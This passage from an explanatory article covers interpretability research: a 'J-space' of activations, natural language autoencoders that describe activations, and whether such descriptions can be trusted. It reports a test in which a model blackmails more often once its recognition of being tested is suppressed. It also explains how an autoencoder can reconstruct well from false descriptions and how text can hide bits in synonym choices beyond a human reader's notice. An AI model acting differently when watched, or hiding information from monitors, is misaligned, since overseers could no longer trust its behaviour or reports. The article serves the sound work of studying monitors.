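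In a stronger test, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. They found a direction for each unspoken concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, without using J. They then split that direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically held only 10 to 15% of its variance, and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they kept the concept's J-space values fixed, swapping the outside part worked in only 6% of trials, so most of its effect had also passed through the J-space.

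The J-space matters much less for other tasks. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked with a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Suppressing the ten strongest directions at each token gave a similar pattern. When the suppression covered the most layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, and translation and summarizing got much worse. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Anthropic's claim in a plain-language summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is somewhat too strong, because the model still did much better on mathematics problems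 when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer directly. Writing out the steps apparently replaced some of what the J-space does.

The J-space therefore works like a narrow channel next to a much larger one. Some tasks depend on it, but it is not a bottleneck layer that everything must pass through. A person can read parts of it and often use them to change the output, but it is incomplete. The method also assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several words to express.

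This matters for using the J-space to monitor a model. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone, directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active. Suppressing them raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180, so the model's recognition of the test had been affecting its behavior. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practiced harmful behavior might bypass the J-space.

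### When "red" means blue

Even if all the information passes through text, a person may misunderstand it. Suppose one model describes pictures of cars and another redraws them from the descriptions. If the first calls every red car blue and every blue car red, and the second reverses the swap, the redrawn pictures will still match the originals, but a person reading the descriptions will get the colors wrong. An autoencoder can similarly rotate its code without losing accuracy, because its decoder can reverse the rotation.

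A penalty on unnatural text would catch some swaps, since "blue blood on a white bandage" is an unlikely phrase. But cars come in both colors. Suppose 30% of the cars are red and 20% are blue, and a model of ordinary text assigns the phrases "red car" and "blue car" those same probabilities. The swap raises the average value of −log p by

0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.04

which is so little that training might never correct it. If the two colors were equally common, it would make no difference at all.

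Models that start with an ordinary knowledge of English have no particular reason to swap two colors, but training may not correct false descriptions if it starts from them. Researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by starting a natural language autoencoder on deliberately false summaries. After training, the autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a version that started from ordinary summaries. However, a separate model judged only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims to be correct. For the version that started from ordinary summaries, the share judged correct fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

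The reconstruction may have worked because the descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which could be enough to recover much of the vector. The false claims could also have differed in consistent ways from text to text, so that the reconstructing model learned to use them as a code. The experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't require true statements, though it used a small model trained on little data, and the Opus 4.6 descriptions were much more accurate.

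### A photograph inside a map

A bottleneck can also look ordinary while carrying extra information that a person doesn't notice. CycleGAN, an image network introduced in 2017, learns to convert between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps. Training rewards it for making maps that look real and for reconstructing the original photographs from those maps.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details, such as skylights on a roof, that weren't visible in the map. The network had stored them in the map's pixels as a pattern too faint for people to see. The researchers could make the network produce a completely different photograph by changing the map almost invisibly. Nobody had designed the network to hide anything. A real map omits most of what is in a photograph, so hiding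 the details was a way to satisfy both training goals.

Text can carry hidden information in the choice between synonyms. If a model writes "big" for one case and "large" for another, the choice conveys one bit that a person would probably ignore. Twenty such choices in a paragraph convey 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million cases, even if every sentence is true.

### Checking the words

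Paraphrasing the text removes most codes of this kind. If replacing "large" with "big" sharply lowers the second model's performance, the exact wording mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the paragraphs and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, but that also removed real content. They concluded that there was little evidence of a hidden code.

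Paraphrasing preserves meaning, however, so it may also preserve a swap. If the second model treated only the word "red" as blue, replacing "red" with "crimson" would change the color of the car and reveal the swap. But if the model also treated "crimson" and the French "rouge" as blue, it would still reconstruct the pictures perfectly. False claims that help with reconstruction could survive paraphrasing for the same reason.

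A better test of meaning is a reader that learns what words mean from other text and then answers questions without further training, because it has had no chance to learn a private code. The classifier in Caption Bottleneck Models is trained separately, but it doesn't provide this test because it learns from the captions. If the captioning model always called red birds blue, the classifier would learn that cardinals are blue.

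*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used Qwen3-8B as a reader of this kind, asking it to guess facts such as the age group of a blog's author or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed more accurately from descriptions of activations than from the original text. This suggests that the descriptions contain useful information in fairly ordinary English. But the model that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so the two may share unusual associations that a person would miss. The test also works only for facts that someone has already labeled.

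People can also edit a description and see whether the original model's behavior changes as the words suggest. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words to match. They converted both versions back into activation vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. In successful cases, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house". This directly tests whether the words have their ordinary meaning, since the couplet should have ended differently if "mouse" had stood for something else in the description. But the edit worked only about half the time, and a failure is hard to interpret because the description could have been wrong, the reconstructed vector could have been inaccurate, or the model could have stored its plan in another layer.
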